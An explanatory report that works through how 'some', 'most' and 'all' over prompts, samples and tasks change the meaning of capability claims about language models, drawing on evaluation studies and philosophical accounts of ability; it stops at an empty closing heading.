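# Quantifier order over prompts and samples in claims about what language models can do

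## Prompts, samples and tasks

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can or cannot do a certain kind of task, such as repairing faulty software or multiplying large numbers. Most such claims about language models (programs that produce text in response to text) rest on tests in which someone gives the model a problem and marks its output right or wrong. But a problem can be worded in many ways, and the model can produce different outputs each time it is given the same wording, so the word "can" covers a lot of variation. Logicians handle this kind of variation with quantifiers, which are expressions such as "some", "most" and "all" that specify how many members of a set a statement holds for.

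Suppose two evaluators test the same small language model on 4,817 × 362. The first tries four wordings, once each. Three produce wrong answers, and the fourth, which asks for the working step by step, produces the right one, 1,743,754. She reports that the model can do the multiplication. The second runs the plainest wording, "What is 4,817 × 362?", five times and gets five wrong answers. He reports that the model cannot do it. Neither has lied or made a mistake, and their reports contradict each other only if both use "can" in the same sense.

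### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A prompt is the full input that a model receives for a task, including any instructions and examples. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The surrounding software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same prompt can produce a different text each time. Each such text is called a sample, or an attempt.

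Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, work through a toy case. A customer-service model has four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of candidate i is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is its score, the sum runs over all the candidates, and T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. At T = 1 the four probabilities come to 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so in more than a third of runs the software picks something other than the top candidate. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the top candidate's share to 0.869. Raising T to 2 cuts that share to 0.453, and the chance of a flat denial climbs to 0.079, about one in thirteen. The scores stay the same throughout.

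Language models compute token probabilities using exponentials, which are never zero. Under plain sampling, every token is therefore possible, and so, strictly speaking, is any text short enough to fit. Even a model with no grasp of arithmetic would print 1,743,754 once in a very long while. Many systems sample only from the likeliest few candidates, which does rule some texts out. A claim that some sample succeeds should therefore state how many samples were drawn.

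At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software takes the highest-scoring token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this removes the randomness, but in practice some remains. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and his colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen3 model. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

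The cause is rounding. Computers add numbers at limited precision, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a server that processes several users' requests together changes that order with the size of the batch. A user's output therefore depends on how busy the server is. The difference is usually too small to show, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes. The model then continues from a different text. When He's team made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical, but the system ran more slowly.

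Two outputs can differ and both be correct, as when one gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens and the other as New York City. But when Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeated greedy runs of the same wording, answers changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

Results can vary more when the model works as an agent, because a scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a run, feeds each output and its consequences back in as new input. One sample is then the complete run from first instruction to finished work. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to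 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced this variation. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different repair strategies. A web page or database that an agent uses may also change between two runs, and as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random seed does not prevent that.

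### From one task to many prompts

A task is a single problem, independent of how it is worded for the model. For example, computing 4,817 × 362 is a task. A template is a fixed wording with gaps that any task of the same kind can fill, such as "What is … × …?". Inserting a task into a template makes a prompt. Twelve templates and 500 tasks make 6,000 prompts, and an evaluator can draw as many samples from each prompt as the budget allows.

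Some philosophers who write about machine learning call a task a "query" and a template a "prompting strategy". Faghih and colleagues call the task an "inquiry" and each wording of it a "formulation". The formulations of an inquiry reword a single question ("What is the capital of France?", "Which city is France's capital?"), so a set of prompts for a task need not come from templates.

The wording of a prompt probably matters less than earlier work suggested. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when it was scored by the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a second language model judged whether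 the written answer matched the correct one, so most of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring method.

Accuracy is a total over many questions, however, so gains on some can cancel losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, using one model per dataset and all 12 templates. The share of questions on which correctness was the same under every template ranged from 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They take this as a sign that templates have little effect. The results are less reassuring for a claim about one particular task, since correctness varied across templates on nearly half the GPQA-Diamond questions. Some of that variation may come from guessing, since a model that is guessing among four options will switch answers after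 small changes to the prompt.

A different result under a second prompt does not prove that the wording caused the change, because rerunning the first prompt might also have given a different result. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that sampling within a single model accounts for 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs on creative tasks. That is enough for an evaluator who takes one sample per prompt to mistake noise for an effect of the prompt.

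Separating the effect of wording from the effect of sampling takes several prompts with several samples from each. Faghih and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions, using seven wordings per question and five samples per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of its questions right, so its answers rarely differed in correctness. Rewording and rerunning are different tests, and the first evaluator's four wordings could produce successes that the second evaluator would take much longer to find by rerunning.

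### The success rate of a prompt

For one task, the possible results form a grid with prompts as rows and samples as columns. Suppose the two evaluators pool their efforts and run all four wordings five times (the results are invented):

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 4,817 × 362? | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0 of 5 |
| Multiply 4,817 by 362. Reply with the number only. | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 1 of 5 |
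| Work out 4,817 × 362 step by step, then state the result. | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 of 5 |
| A depot holds 4,817 crates of 362 bottles. How many bottles is that? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 2 of 5 |

The first evaluator's original test was the first column. The second evaluator's was the first row.

For a fixed task, the success rate p(x) is the probability that one sample on prompt x succeeds. The last column estimates it at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. These estimates are rough because each is based on only five samples. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.3 has about a one in six chance of failing on all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so the second evaluator cannot even be sure that his own prompt never works.

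An evaluator chooses the prompts in the rows and can reuse any of them later, but controls only the number of samples drawn on each. The columns only number those samples, so the third sample in one row has no connection with the third in the next. If the samples on a prompt are independent, their order carries no information, and p(x) fully describes how often that prompt works. For a given k, the two common scores for repeated sampling, pass@k (at least one success in k samples) and pass^k (k successes in k samples), depend only on the success rates.

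A success rate also depends on the settings used. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, in a minimal scaffold, solved 31.4% of the repair tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Devstral-2 did about equally well at temperatures 0.2 and zero. These figures are averages over 500 tasks, but an average could hardly fall by 11 points unless the success rate fell on many individual prompts. A report of p(x) is incomplete without the temperature and the scaffold.

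### "Some", "most" and "all"

"Some" means at least one, "all" means every one, and "most" means more than half. Each ranges over a set, called its domain. "Some prompt works" is a modest claim if the domain is the four wordings in the table, but a trivial one if the domain includes prompts that contain the answer. Samples can be drawn without limit, so "most samples" has to be defined by probability, and an evaluator has to set a threshold for the success rate. With the threshold at one half, only the step-by-step prompt in the table appears to pass.

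The order of two quantifiers can change the meaning of a sentence. "One key opens every door" is true only of a building with a master key. "Every door has a key that opens it" is true of nearly any building, including one where each door needs a different key. The first sentence implies the second, but not the reverse.

The same is true of "most". If a committee has three members, one free only on Monday, one only on Tuesday and one only on Wednesday, then most members (in fact all) have a day that suits them, but no day suits most members.

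Every task can have a template that works even if no single template works for all of them. This would be true of three multiplications and three templates if each template were reliable only on a different multiplication. A user who has a template that works for every task can reuse it. A user without one has to search for a new wording for each task, and may not recognize one that works if the answer is hard to check.

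A capability claim can range over prompts, samples and tasks. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how changes to the prompt affect scores, expresses correctness as a function of all three, Y(D, P, R), where D is the data item, P is the change to the prompt, and R is the run. Its experiment used one run for each item and change, so it could not estimate the effect of R separately, and some of what it counts as sensitivity to the prompt may be run-to-run noise.

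Ordinary claims about what a model can do usually leave all three unstated. "The model can multiply four-digit numbers by three-digit ones" doesn't specify whether it can do so for all such pairs or most, with any prompt wording or only one that was hard to find, on the first attempt or the fiftieth. The two evaluators could have been more specific. She could have reported that at least one of four wordings gave the right answer on its only attempt, and he could have reported that one wording failed on all five. Stated this way, the reports are compatible, and since both concern a single pair of numbers, neither does much to settle whether the model can multiply.

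## The possible readings and what follows from what

A capability claim about a single task leaves open how many of the prompts work and how often a prompt has to succeed to count as working. If the answer to each can be "some", "most" or "all", there are nine possible claims. People often infer one of these claims from another, and many of those inferences are invalid.

Quantifiers over prompts only require counting prompts, while each quantifier over samples becomes a condition on p(x), the success rate on prompt x. "All samples succeed" means that p(x) is 1. "Most samples succeed" means that p(x) is at least one half (exactly half counts as most by convention). "Some sample succeeds" means that p(x) is at least s, a small rate that depends on how many samples the evaluator is willing to draw. The grid and proofs below are original to this report, and the models in them are invented.

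| | Some sample | Most samples | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some prompt | Some wording works if you retry it enough. At least one prompt has p(x) ≥ s. | Some wording usually works. At least one prompt has p(x) ≥ ½. | Some wording never fails. At least one prompt has p(x) = 1. |
| Most prompts | Most wordings work if you retry them enough. More than half have p(x) ≥ s. | Most wordings usually work. More than half have p(x) ≥ ½. | Most wordings never fail. More than half have p(x) = 1. |
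| All prompts | Any wording works if you retry it enough. Every prompt has p(x) ≥ s. | Any wording usually works. Every prompt has p(x) ≥ ½. | No wording ever fails. Every prompt has p(x) = 1. |

Each claim's short name gives its quantifier over prompts, then its quantifier over samples, so "some–most" is the claim that some prompt works in most samples.

The four wordings of 4,817 × 362 had estimated success rates of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If we treat those estimates as exact and set s at 0.06, some–some and some–most are true, and so is most–some, since three of the four wordings produced a success. On the same data, "The model can do this multiplication" is therefore true on these three readings and false on the other six.

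### How many samples "some" allows

Plain sampling gives every text some chance of appearing, so unless retries are limited, every claim in the left column of the grid is true of any model, however bad. The claims in the right column are false even of very good models, because a prompt that succeeds 99.9% of the time will eventually fail. Only the claims in the middle column don't depend on the number of samples.

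The remedy for the left column is to state a number of samples, k. If samples are independent, the chance of at least one success in k of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose "some sample succeeds" means that the chance of at least one success in k independent samples is at least 95%. Then the probability s that a single sample succeeds must be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is close to 3/k for large k.

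| Samples allowed (k) | Lowest success rate that qualifies (s) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.058 |
| 256 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

At k = 5 the required rate is already below one half, so a prompt that usually works also works if retried. With four samples or fewer, a prompt that usually works may have less than a 95% chance of working when retried, so the left column would no longer be the weakest.

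Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, count a question as within a model's reach if the model's success rate on it exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.001. By the formula above, a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success, and a prompt with a rate of 0.001 needs about 3,000. Kim and colleagues drew 256 samples per question. When all 256 failed, they concluded with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 0.012, which follows from the same formula.

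k must also be small enough that guessing is unlikely to succeed. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Guessing one of those values at random each time would give an 82% chance of hitting the right one within 50 samples. Fifty samples would be reasonable for a task like 4,817 × 362, where a blind guess has almost no chance, but far too many for a multiple-choice question.

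In practice, the choice of k can change a result by a factor of two or more. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small models 5,694 requests from a safety benchmark and counted unsafe responses. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 771 requests produced at least one unsafe response in five samples. In a separate run with 150 samples per request, 1,554 did, though the overall share of unsafe responses rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%. For Gemma 3n E4B, the count rose from 84 to 290 while the overall share stayed at 0.63%. The requests were not rewordings of one task, but the same arithmetic applies to a set of wordings.

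### Exchanging the strengths

"Some wording usually works" and "most wordings work if you retry them enough" can both sound like saying that the model can do the task, though not every time. The first (some–most) requires only one prompt to work, but on most of its samples. The second (most–some) requires most prompts to work, but on only one sample each. Two models with ten prompts each are enough to prove that neither claim implies the other.

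| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | one prompt at 0.9, nine at 0 | all ten at 0.09 |
| Mean success rate | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Does some prompt usually work? | Yes | No |
| Do most prompts give a success within 50 samples? | No, only one of ten | Yes, each with a 99% chance |

For model B, the chance that a prompt fails 50 times in a row is 0.91⁵⁰, or about 0.009. Model A therefore makes some–most true and most–some false, and model B does the reverse. (In model A, a rate of one in a billion would do just as well as 0.)

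An evaluator who drew 50 samples from each of the ten prompts would expect 45 successes out of 500 with either model. With model A, all the successes would come from one prompt, which gives a right answer nine times out of ten, and retrying the other prompts would never produce one. With model B, switching among the ten prompts doesn't help, and about 91% of the answers are wrong, so the model is useful only to someone who can recognize a right answer.

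Dragoi and colleagues make a similar comparison across tasks, between a hypothetical model that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both models average 0.5. To tell them apart, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the success rate is at least τ. The same measure works for prompts. Let G(t) be the share of prompts with a success rate of at least t. For model A, G(t) is 0.1 for every t above 0 up to 0.9. For model B, it is 1 for t up to 0.09 and 0 after that. Each claim in the grid requires G(t) to be above 0, above ½, or equal to 1, with t set to s, ½ or 1.

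Tests can partly show whether real models are more like A or B. In Broadwater and Broadwater's test of 5,694 requests, Qwen was closer to model A, because the risk was concentrated in a minority of requests. If every request had carried the same 7.5% risk per sample, about 32% of them would have produced an unsafe response within five samples, and practically all of them within 150. The actual shares were 13.5% and 27.3%. The 27.3% is uncertain, because the program that labelled responses agreed with a human marker on only 80% of a test set of 200, and one wrongly flagged response among 150 is enough to count a request as unsafe.

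The two models also differ in where their variance comes from. For an outcome that is either right or wrong, the total variance is a(1 − a), where a is the mean, so it is 0.0819 for both models. Differences between prompts account for 89% of it in model A and none of it in model B, where all the variation comes from resampling. *p1* (2026), a paper on automatically improving system prompts (standing instructions that precede a user's message), uses the ratio of the variance among prompts to the variance among responses to measure how easily a real difference between prompts can be detected. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt, and a smaller but still substantial share to resampling. Originality is a matter of degree, so those shares don't translate into success rates, but they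 suggest that real cases lie somewhere between A and B.

### The map of implications

Some of the nine claims imply others. A prompt that never fails usually works, and one that usually works will succeed if retried at least five times. Likewise, if all prompts work then most do, and if most do then some do. Each arrow below points from a claim to one it implies.

```
some–some  ←  some–most  ←  some–all
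    ↑             ↑             ↑
most–some  ←  most–most  ←  most–all
    ↑             ↑             ↑
all–some   ←  all–most   ←  all–all
```

The horizontal arrows depend on monotonicity. If some A are B, and every B is C, then some A are C, and the same holds with "most" or "all" in place of "some". Here A is the set of prompts, B might be those with a success rate of at least one half, and C those with a rate of at least s. The vertical arrows hold only if the domain contains at least one prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) notes that in modern logic, unlike Aristotle's, "all A are B" is true when there are no A. An evaluator whose filters have removed every prompt could therefore assert all–all without having any prompt that works.

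Following the arrows gives every valid implication between the claims. To prove that there are no others, it is enough to rule out any implication that runs downward or to the right. Four models with ten prompts each do so:

| Success rates of the ten prompts | Claims that are true |
|---|---|
| one at 1, nine at 0 | the "some prompt" row only |
| six at 1, four at 0 | the "some prompt" and "most prompts" rows |
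| all at 0.09 | the "some sample" column only, with k = 50 |
| all at 0.6 | the "some sample" and "most samples" columns |

For the model with one prompt at 1 and nine at 0, every claim in the top row is true and every claim below it is false, so no claim in the top row implies any claim in a lower row. With six prompts at 1 and four at 0, every claim in the middle row is true and every claim below it is false, so no claim in the middle row implies a lower one either. The remaining two models show that no claim implies any claim in a column further to the right.

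That leaves nine pairs of claims in which neither implies the other, including the pair that models A and B separate. The most extreme pair is some–all and all–some. A model can have one wording that never fails and others that never work, or it can succeed on any wording with enough retries but be unreliable on every one.

For refutations, the arrows on the map reverse. If no wording usually works, then most–most and all–most are false, and so is everything in the right column. Most–some and all–some may still be true, as model B illustrates.

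Tests with many samples per prompt have found these gaps in real models. For the *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 198 hard science questions, 100 times each under each of several wordings. Under the standard wording, it answered 17.7% of the questions correctly in at least 51 of the 100 runs but not in all of them. Even 100 correct answers would not have proved a success rate of 1, since a prompt with a rate of 0.99 has about a 37% chance of succeeding in all 100 runs.

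They also compared a polite opening ("Please answer the following question") with a commanding one ("I order you to answer the following question"). Over all 198 questions, the two did not differ significantly. But on one question their success rates differed by 0.61, and on another by 0.63 in the opposite direction. Gaps that large mean that one rate was above 0.6 and the other below 0.4, so on each of these two questions some wording usually worked, but not every wording did. These were the largest differences among the 198 questions, and selecting the largest tends to exaggerate them, but with 100 runs per wording, chance alone would hardly ever produce gaps of that size.

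### Changing only the order

In models A and B, "some" and "most" switched places, so "most" applied to prompts instead of samples. A different change keeps "some" with prompts and "most" with samples but reverses their order, so "some prompt succeeds on most samples" becomes "on most samples, some prompt succeeds".

The reversed sentence makes little sense as it stands, because each sample belongs to only one prompt. It needs a unit that all the prompts share, such as a round consisting of one sample from each prompt. The reversed claim is then that in most rounds, at least one prompt succeeds.

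The original claim implies this one. If a particular prompt succeeds in at least half of all rounds, then at least half of all rounds contain a success. The converse fails. Suppose ten prompts each have a success rate of 0.3 and the samples are independent. All ten fail in a given round with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so about 97% of rounds contain a success. But different prompts succeed in different rounds, and none succeeds in half of them.

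Changing the order of the quantifiers therefore weakens the some–most claim, while exchanging their strengths produces an unrelated claim. Model B doesn't satisfy the original claim, but it satisfies the weaker one because it has at least one success in 61% of its rounds. Anyone relying on the weaker claim has to run all ten prompts and then work out which answer is right.

Whether a change of order is safe depends on the quantifiers. Engström (2026), in *Generalized Quantifiers*, says that one quantifier dominates another when putting it first always implies the reverse order. "Some" dominates "all", as in the case of the master key. A result that goes back to the logician Dag Westerståhl gives a complete answer for finite domains and quantifiers that stay true when more members satisfy the condition, such as "some", "most" and "all". Apart from trivial cases, one order implies the other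 only if the first quantifier is "some" or the second is "all". For example, "some priest visited at least half of the cities" implies that at least half of the cities were each visited by some priest.

Altman, Peterzil and Winter, in *Scope Dominance with Upward Monotone Quantifiers*, give a short proof, which is easiest to follow on a small table. Suppose an evaluator tries three prompts in three rounds:

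| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Prompt 2 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prompt 3 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Most prompts succeed in most rounds, because prompts 1 and 2 each succeed in two of the three rounds. But it is false that in most rounds most prompts succeed, since only round 2 has two successes.

The table is built from the smallest group of prompts that counts as "most", here two, and two majorities of rounds whose overlap is not itself a majority, here rounds 1 and 2 for one and rounds 2 and 3 for the other. One prompt in the group succeeds in one of these majorities, and the rest of the group succeeds in the other. Only rounds in the overlap then have enough successful prompts, and there are too few of them to make a majority. This method does not work if the first quantifier is "some", because a single prompt is enough and there is no group to split. It also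 does not work if the second is "all", because two sets that each contain every round overlap in every round.

For a finished table of results with at least three prompts and three rounds, five of the nine claims imply their reversed versions: the three that begin with "some prompt", plus most–all and all–all. Reversing any of the other four can turn a true claim into a false one. For example, if ten prompts each succeed independently at a rate of 0.6, each prompt usually works, but all ten succeed together in only about 0.6% of rounds.

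Engström also discusses a branching reading, in which neither quantifier comes first. Applied to "most" and "most", it requires a majority of prompts and a majority of rounds such that each of those prompts succeeds in each of those rounds. This reading implies both ordinary orders, and it is false of the table above. Among prompts that sometimes fail, it requires the failures to occur largely in the same rounds. An outage in a tool that an agent relies on could cause this, but with independent samples it would happen only by chance.

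### What an average guarantees

Evaluators often report only a mean success rate over a set of prompts. Models A and B have the same mean, but different claims are true of them, so the mean alone does not always show which readings are true. A high enough mean does show whether some of them are true.

Let a be the mean success rate, t a threshold below 1, and b the share of prompts with a success rate of t or more. Prompts in that share have a success rate of at most 1, and the others have less than t. So

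a ≤ b × 1 + (1 − b) × t

and solving for b gives

b ≥ (a − t) / (1 − t)

The derivation is the text's own, but the result is the standard Markov's inequality applied to failure rates. It also follows from Dragoi and colleagues' proof that the area under the Cover@τ curve equals the mean. The curve is at most 1 to the left of t and at most G(t) from t onward, so the area is at most t + (1 − t)G(t).

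With a mean of 0.9 and a threshold of one half, the bound is 0.4/0.5, so at least 80% of the prompts usually work. No better general guarantee is possible. If 801 of 1,000 prompts never fail and the other 199 succeed just under half the time, the mean is still about 0.9. The guarantee weakens quickly as the mean falls or the threshold rises:

| Mean success rate | Share guaranteed at ½ or more | Share guaranteed at 0.9 or more |
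|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | none |
| 0.75 | 50% | none |
| 0.9 | 80% | none |
| 0.95 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% |

Where the table has "none", the formula gives zero or less. A mean of 0.9 still ensures that at least one prompt has a success rate of 0.9 or more, since the rates can't all be below their mean.

A low mean can rule claims out. If the mean is a, the share of prompts with a success rate of t or above can be no more than a/t, because those prompts alone contribute at least t times their share to the mean. Models A and B have a mean of 0.09, so at most 18% of prompts can usually work for either model. Together, the two bounds show that a mean of 0.75 or more establishes the most–most claim, that most wordings usually work, and a mean of 0.25 or less refutes it. If the mean is in between, the claim could be true or false.

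Claims about all prompts require a much higher mean success rate. A mean of 0.9 can come from nine prompts with a success rate of 1 and one with a rate of 0. To guarantee that every prompt usually works, the mean must be at least 0.95 for ten prompts and at least 0.995 for 100.

An evaluator can use these bounds without knowing the success rate of any individual prompt. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 wordings of one task, draws a single sample from each, and gets 900 successes. One sample gives almost no information about its prompt's success rate. Still, allowing for sampling error, the mean success rate across wordings is probably no lower than 0.88, in which case at least 76% of the wordings usually work. Drawing all 1,000 samples from one wording would give a precise estimate of that wording's success rate but no information about the other 999.

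If the mean pools many tasks, however, the bound applies to pairs of a task and a template. With a mean of 0.9 over 500 tasks and 12 templates, at least 80% of the 6,000 prompts usually work. But some tasks may have no template that works, because the model could fail the same 50 tasks under every template and always succeed on the rest.

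## Philosophical accounts of ability with two layers

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person able to do something, and much of the disagreement concerns the same two layers as the grid of readings. A person chooses among options, and each option can turn out in several ways that she doesn't fully control. Similarly, an evaluator chooses a prompt and then gets whatever sample the model produces. All but one of the accounts below are about people, so the translations into prompts and samples are this report's, and some fit badly.

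### Simple possibility

Many linguists treat "can" as a kind of "some". On this account, which David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer developed in the 1970s, a person can do something if she does it in at least one possible situation compatible with the relevant facts about her and her surroundings.

In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) test the account on a game of darts. Jo needs a bullseye to win, and her young child Susie asks to take the throw, claiming that she can hit it. Susie rarely hits even the board, and no dart of hers has ever stuck. But nothing about her arm or the room rules out a bullseye, so on the simple account her claim is plainly true. Mandelkern and colleagues think it is clearly true that a bullseye could happen, but neither clearly true nor clearly false that Susie can hit one.

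In the grid, the simple account is "some prompt, some sample" with no limit on the number of samples. Susie's throw is like a prompt with a tiny success rate.

Ignoring out-of-the-ordinary situations does not solve the problem, because it would also exclude things Susie can do. She can say "The world is everything that is the case", though a small child saying that would be at least as unusual as one hitting a bullseye. The same difficulty arises with language models. A model will almost never print a particular twenty-word sentence unprompted, but it may do so nearly every time when prompted to. How often a result follows a suitably chosen prompt therefore matters more to ability than how rare the result is among everything the model produces.

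### Kenny's cards

Anthony Kenny raised a logical objection to the simple account in 1976. A player drawing from a shuffled, face-down deck can pick a card that is red or black, since any card will do, but she can't pick a red card on request or a black card on request. The account doesn't allow this combination, because if there is a possible situation in which she picks a red or black card, then there is one in which she picks a red card or one in which she picks a black card.

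A second quantifier removes the difficulty. Let the options be the 52 positions in the deck, and let the outcomes be the possible orders of the cards. Every position gives a red or black card under every order, but no position gives a red card under every order, and no position gives a black card under every order. So "some option succeeds in all its outcomes" is true of picking a red or black card, but false of picking a red card and false of picking a black card.

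"Most" works nearly as well as "all". Each position gives a red card under exactly half of the orders, which counts as "most" under the grid's convention, so the example falls on the boundary. Using suits instead of colours avoids this problem, since each position gives a heart under only a quarter of the orders.

The same thing happens with prompts. Suppose a model guesses on a four-option question, so that every sample names an option but only about a quarter name the right one. "Some wording usually works" is then true of naming an option but false of naming the right one, or any other particular option. Even "some sample" avoids Kenny's objection if the number of samples is limited. If a success rate has to reach 0.06 to count, two different outputs with rates of 0.04 each fall short separately, while "one or the other" reaches 0.08. Only the unlimited version still allows the bad inference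 from "the model can produce one or the other" to "the model can produce the first, or it can produce the second".

### A guarantee of success

Mark Brown's 1988 account of ability has this two-layer form. As Kikkert (2022) describes it in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, a person can do something if there is some act such that she succeeds in every situation where she performs that act. For language models, this corresponds to "some prompt, all samples", the claim that at least one prompt succeeds on every sample.

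The usual objection to Brown's account is that able people sometimes fail. Very good prompts also sometimes fail, so on this account they would not give a model the ability.

Mandelkern and colleagues raise a different objection, about how Brown's account handles "can" with two negations. "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" should mean that she will eat one whatever she tries. On Brown's account, it means only that she might eat one whatever she does. Similarly, "The model cannot help inventing references" would be true on Brown's account if every prompt produced an invented reference once in a thousand samples. Most people would expect the claim to mean that invented references are far more frequent.

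### Trying something that would work

G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. This handles Susie's case fairly well, since it is unclear whether she would hit the bullseye if she tried, but clear that she would utter the sentence. But it gets other cases wrong. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally. A good golfer may be able to make an easy shot and still miss it when he tries.

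Mandelkern and colleagues keep Moore's conditional and put a quantifier over actions in front of it. On their account, a person can do something if there is some practically available action such that she would do it if she tried that action. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper. A golfer who aimed to the left of a tree and had his ball blown off course by a gust could have made the shot, because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right.

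This account fits prompts well, though not perfectly. Asking a model "What is 4,817 × 362?" is like Moore's direct attempt, and asking it to work step by step is like trying another action that happens to bring about the result. If the model would have succeeded with the step-by-step prompt, its failure on the direct question doesn't show inability.

In interpreting "would", Mandelkern and colleagues follow the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and assume that for each action there is a single closest situation in which the person tries it, and hence a single outcome. This holds for a model under greedy decoding if the software has removed the rounding noise. Each prompt then has one output, so "some sample", "most samples" and "all samples" are equivalent. Under random sampling, there is no obvious fact about which text an unused prompt would have produced. If the prompt's success rate is 0.3,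 "it would succeed" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, which is also what they conclude about Susie. They mention an alternative on which such a conditional is probably false. That seems to fit prompts better, because the success rate can then serve as the probability that the conditional is true.

Mandelkern and colleagues treat Kenny's card example similarly. For one particular draw, they accept the inference Kenny rejected, so either the player can draw a red card or she can draw a black one, though there may be no fact about which. Their account blocks the inference for claims about what she can generally do.

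### Who has to know which option works

Without some limit on the available actions, the account would count too many things as abilities. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a grid of a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. Lizzie may press one button but doesn't know which one wins. One action, pressing the seventh button, would win, yet it sounds wrong to say that she can win. So they generally require the person to know that the action would get the result. A bystander who knows the answer can still say truly, "She can win, she just has to push the seventh button." They call this the objective reading, and they call the reading that depends on Lizzie's own knowledge the subjective reading.

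Similarly, suppose a model succeeds on one prompt in a hundred. An evaluator who has found that prompt can say that the model can do the task. But a user who has the same hundred prompts, a single attempt and no idea which prompt works would be unwise to rely on that claim.

But in the button case Lizzie both chooses the action and has the ability. With a language model, someone else chooses the prompt, while the claim is about the model. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss this problem for elevators, since an elevator that can carry 3,000 pounds doesn't try to do so. They suggest that "the elevator can carry 3,000 pounds" means that enough normal people have some available action such that, if they tried it, the elevator would carry the load. For a model, this becomes "enough normal users have a prompt that would work", which adds a layer of users above the prompts. Different users may have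 different prompts, so the claim doesn't imply that any one prompt would work for all of them.

In 2023 work on conditional accounts of ability, the philosopher Simon Kittle lists examples that are harder to handle this way: a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, and certain enzymes are not able to digest fibrous proteins. These are ordinary uses of "able", but neither the atmosphere nor the enzymes try to do anything, and the atmosphere, unlike an elevator, has no operator. The examples are evidence against including trying in the general meaning of "can". They are a weaker objection to applying the account to language models, because someone usually writes the prompts.

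Quantifier order also matters in Mandelkern and colleagues' account, which treats a general ability as a specific one with "generally" added in one of two places. "John can speak Greek" may mean that in most normal situations there is something he can do to speak Greek, so he already speaks it. Or it may mean that there is something he can do now, such as taking lessons, after which he would normally speak Greek. If tasks replace situations, the first reading is that most tasks have some prompt that works, and the second is that a single intervention works for most tasks. That intervention could be a prompt template. It could also be further training, like John's lessons, but then it is doubtful that the claim is still about the same model.

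### A single proportion

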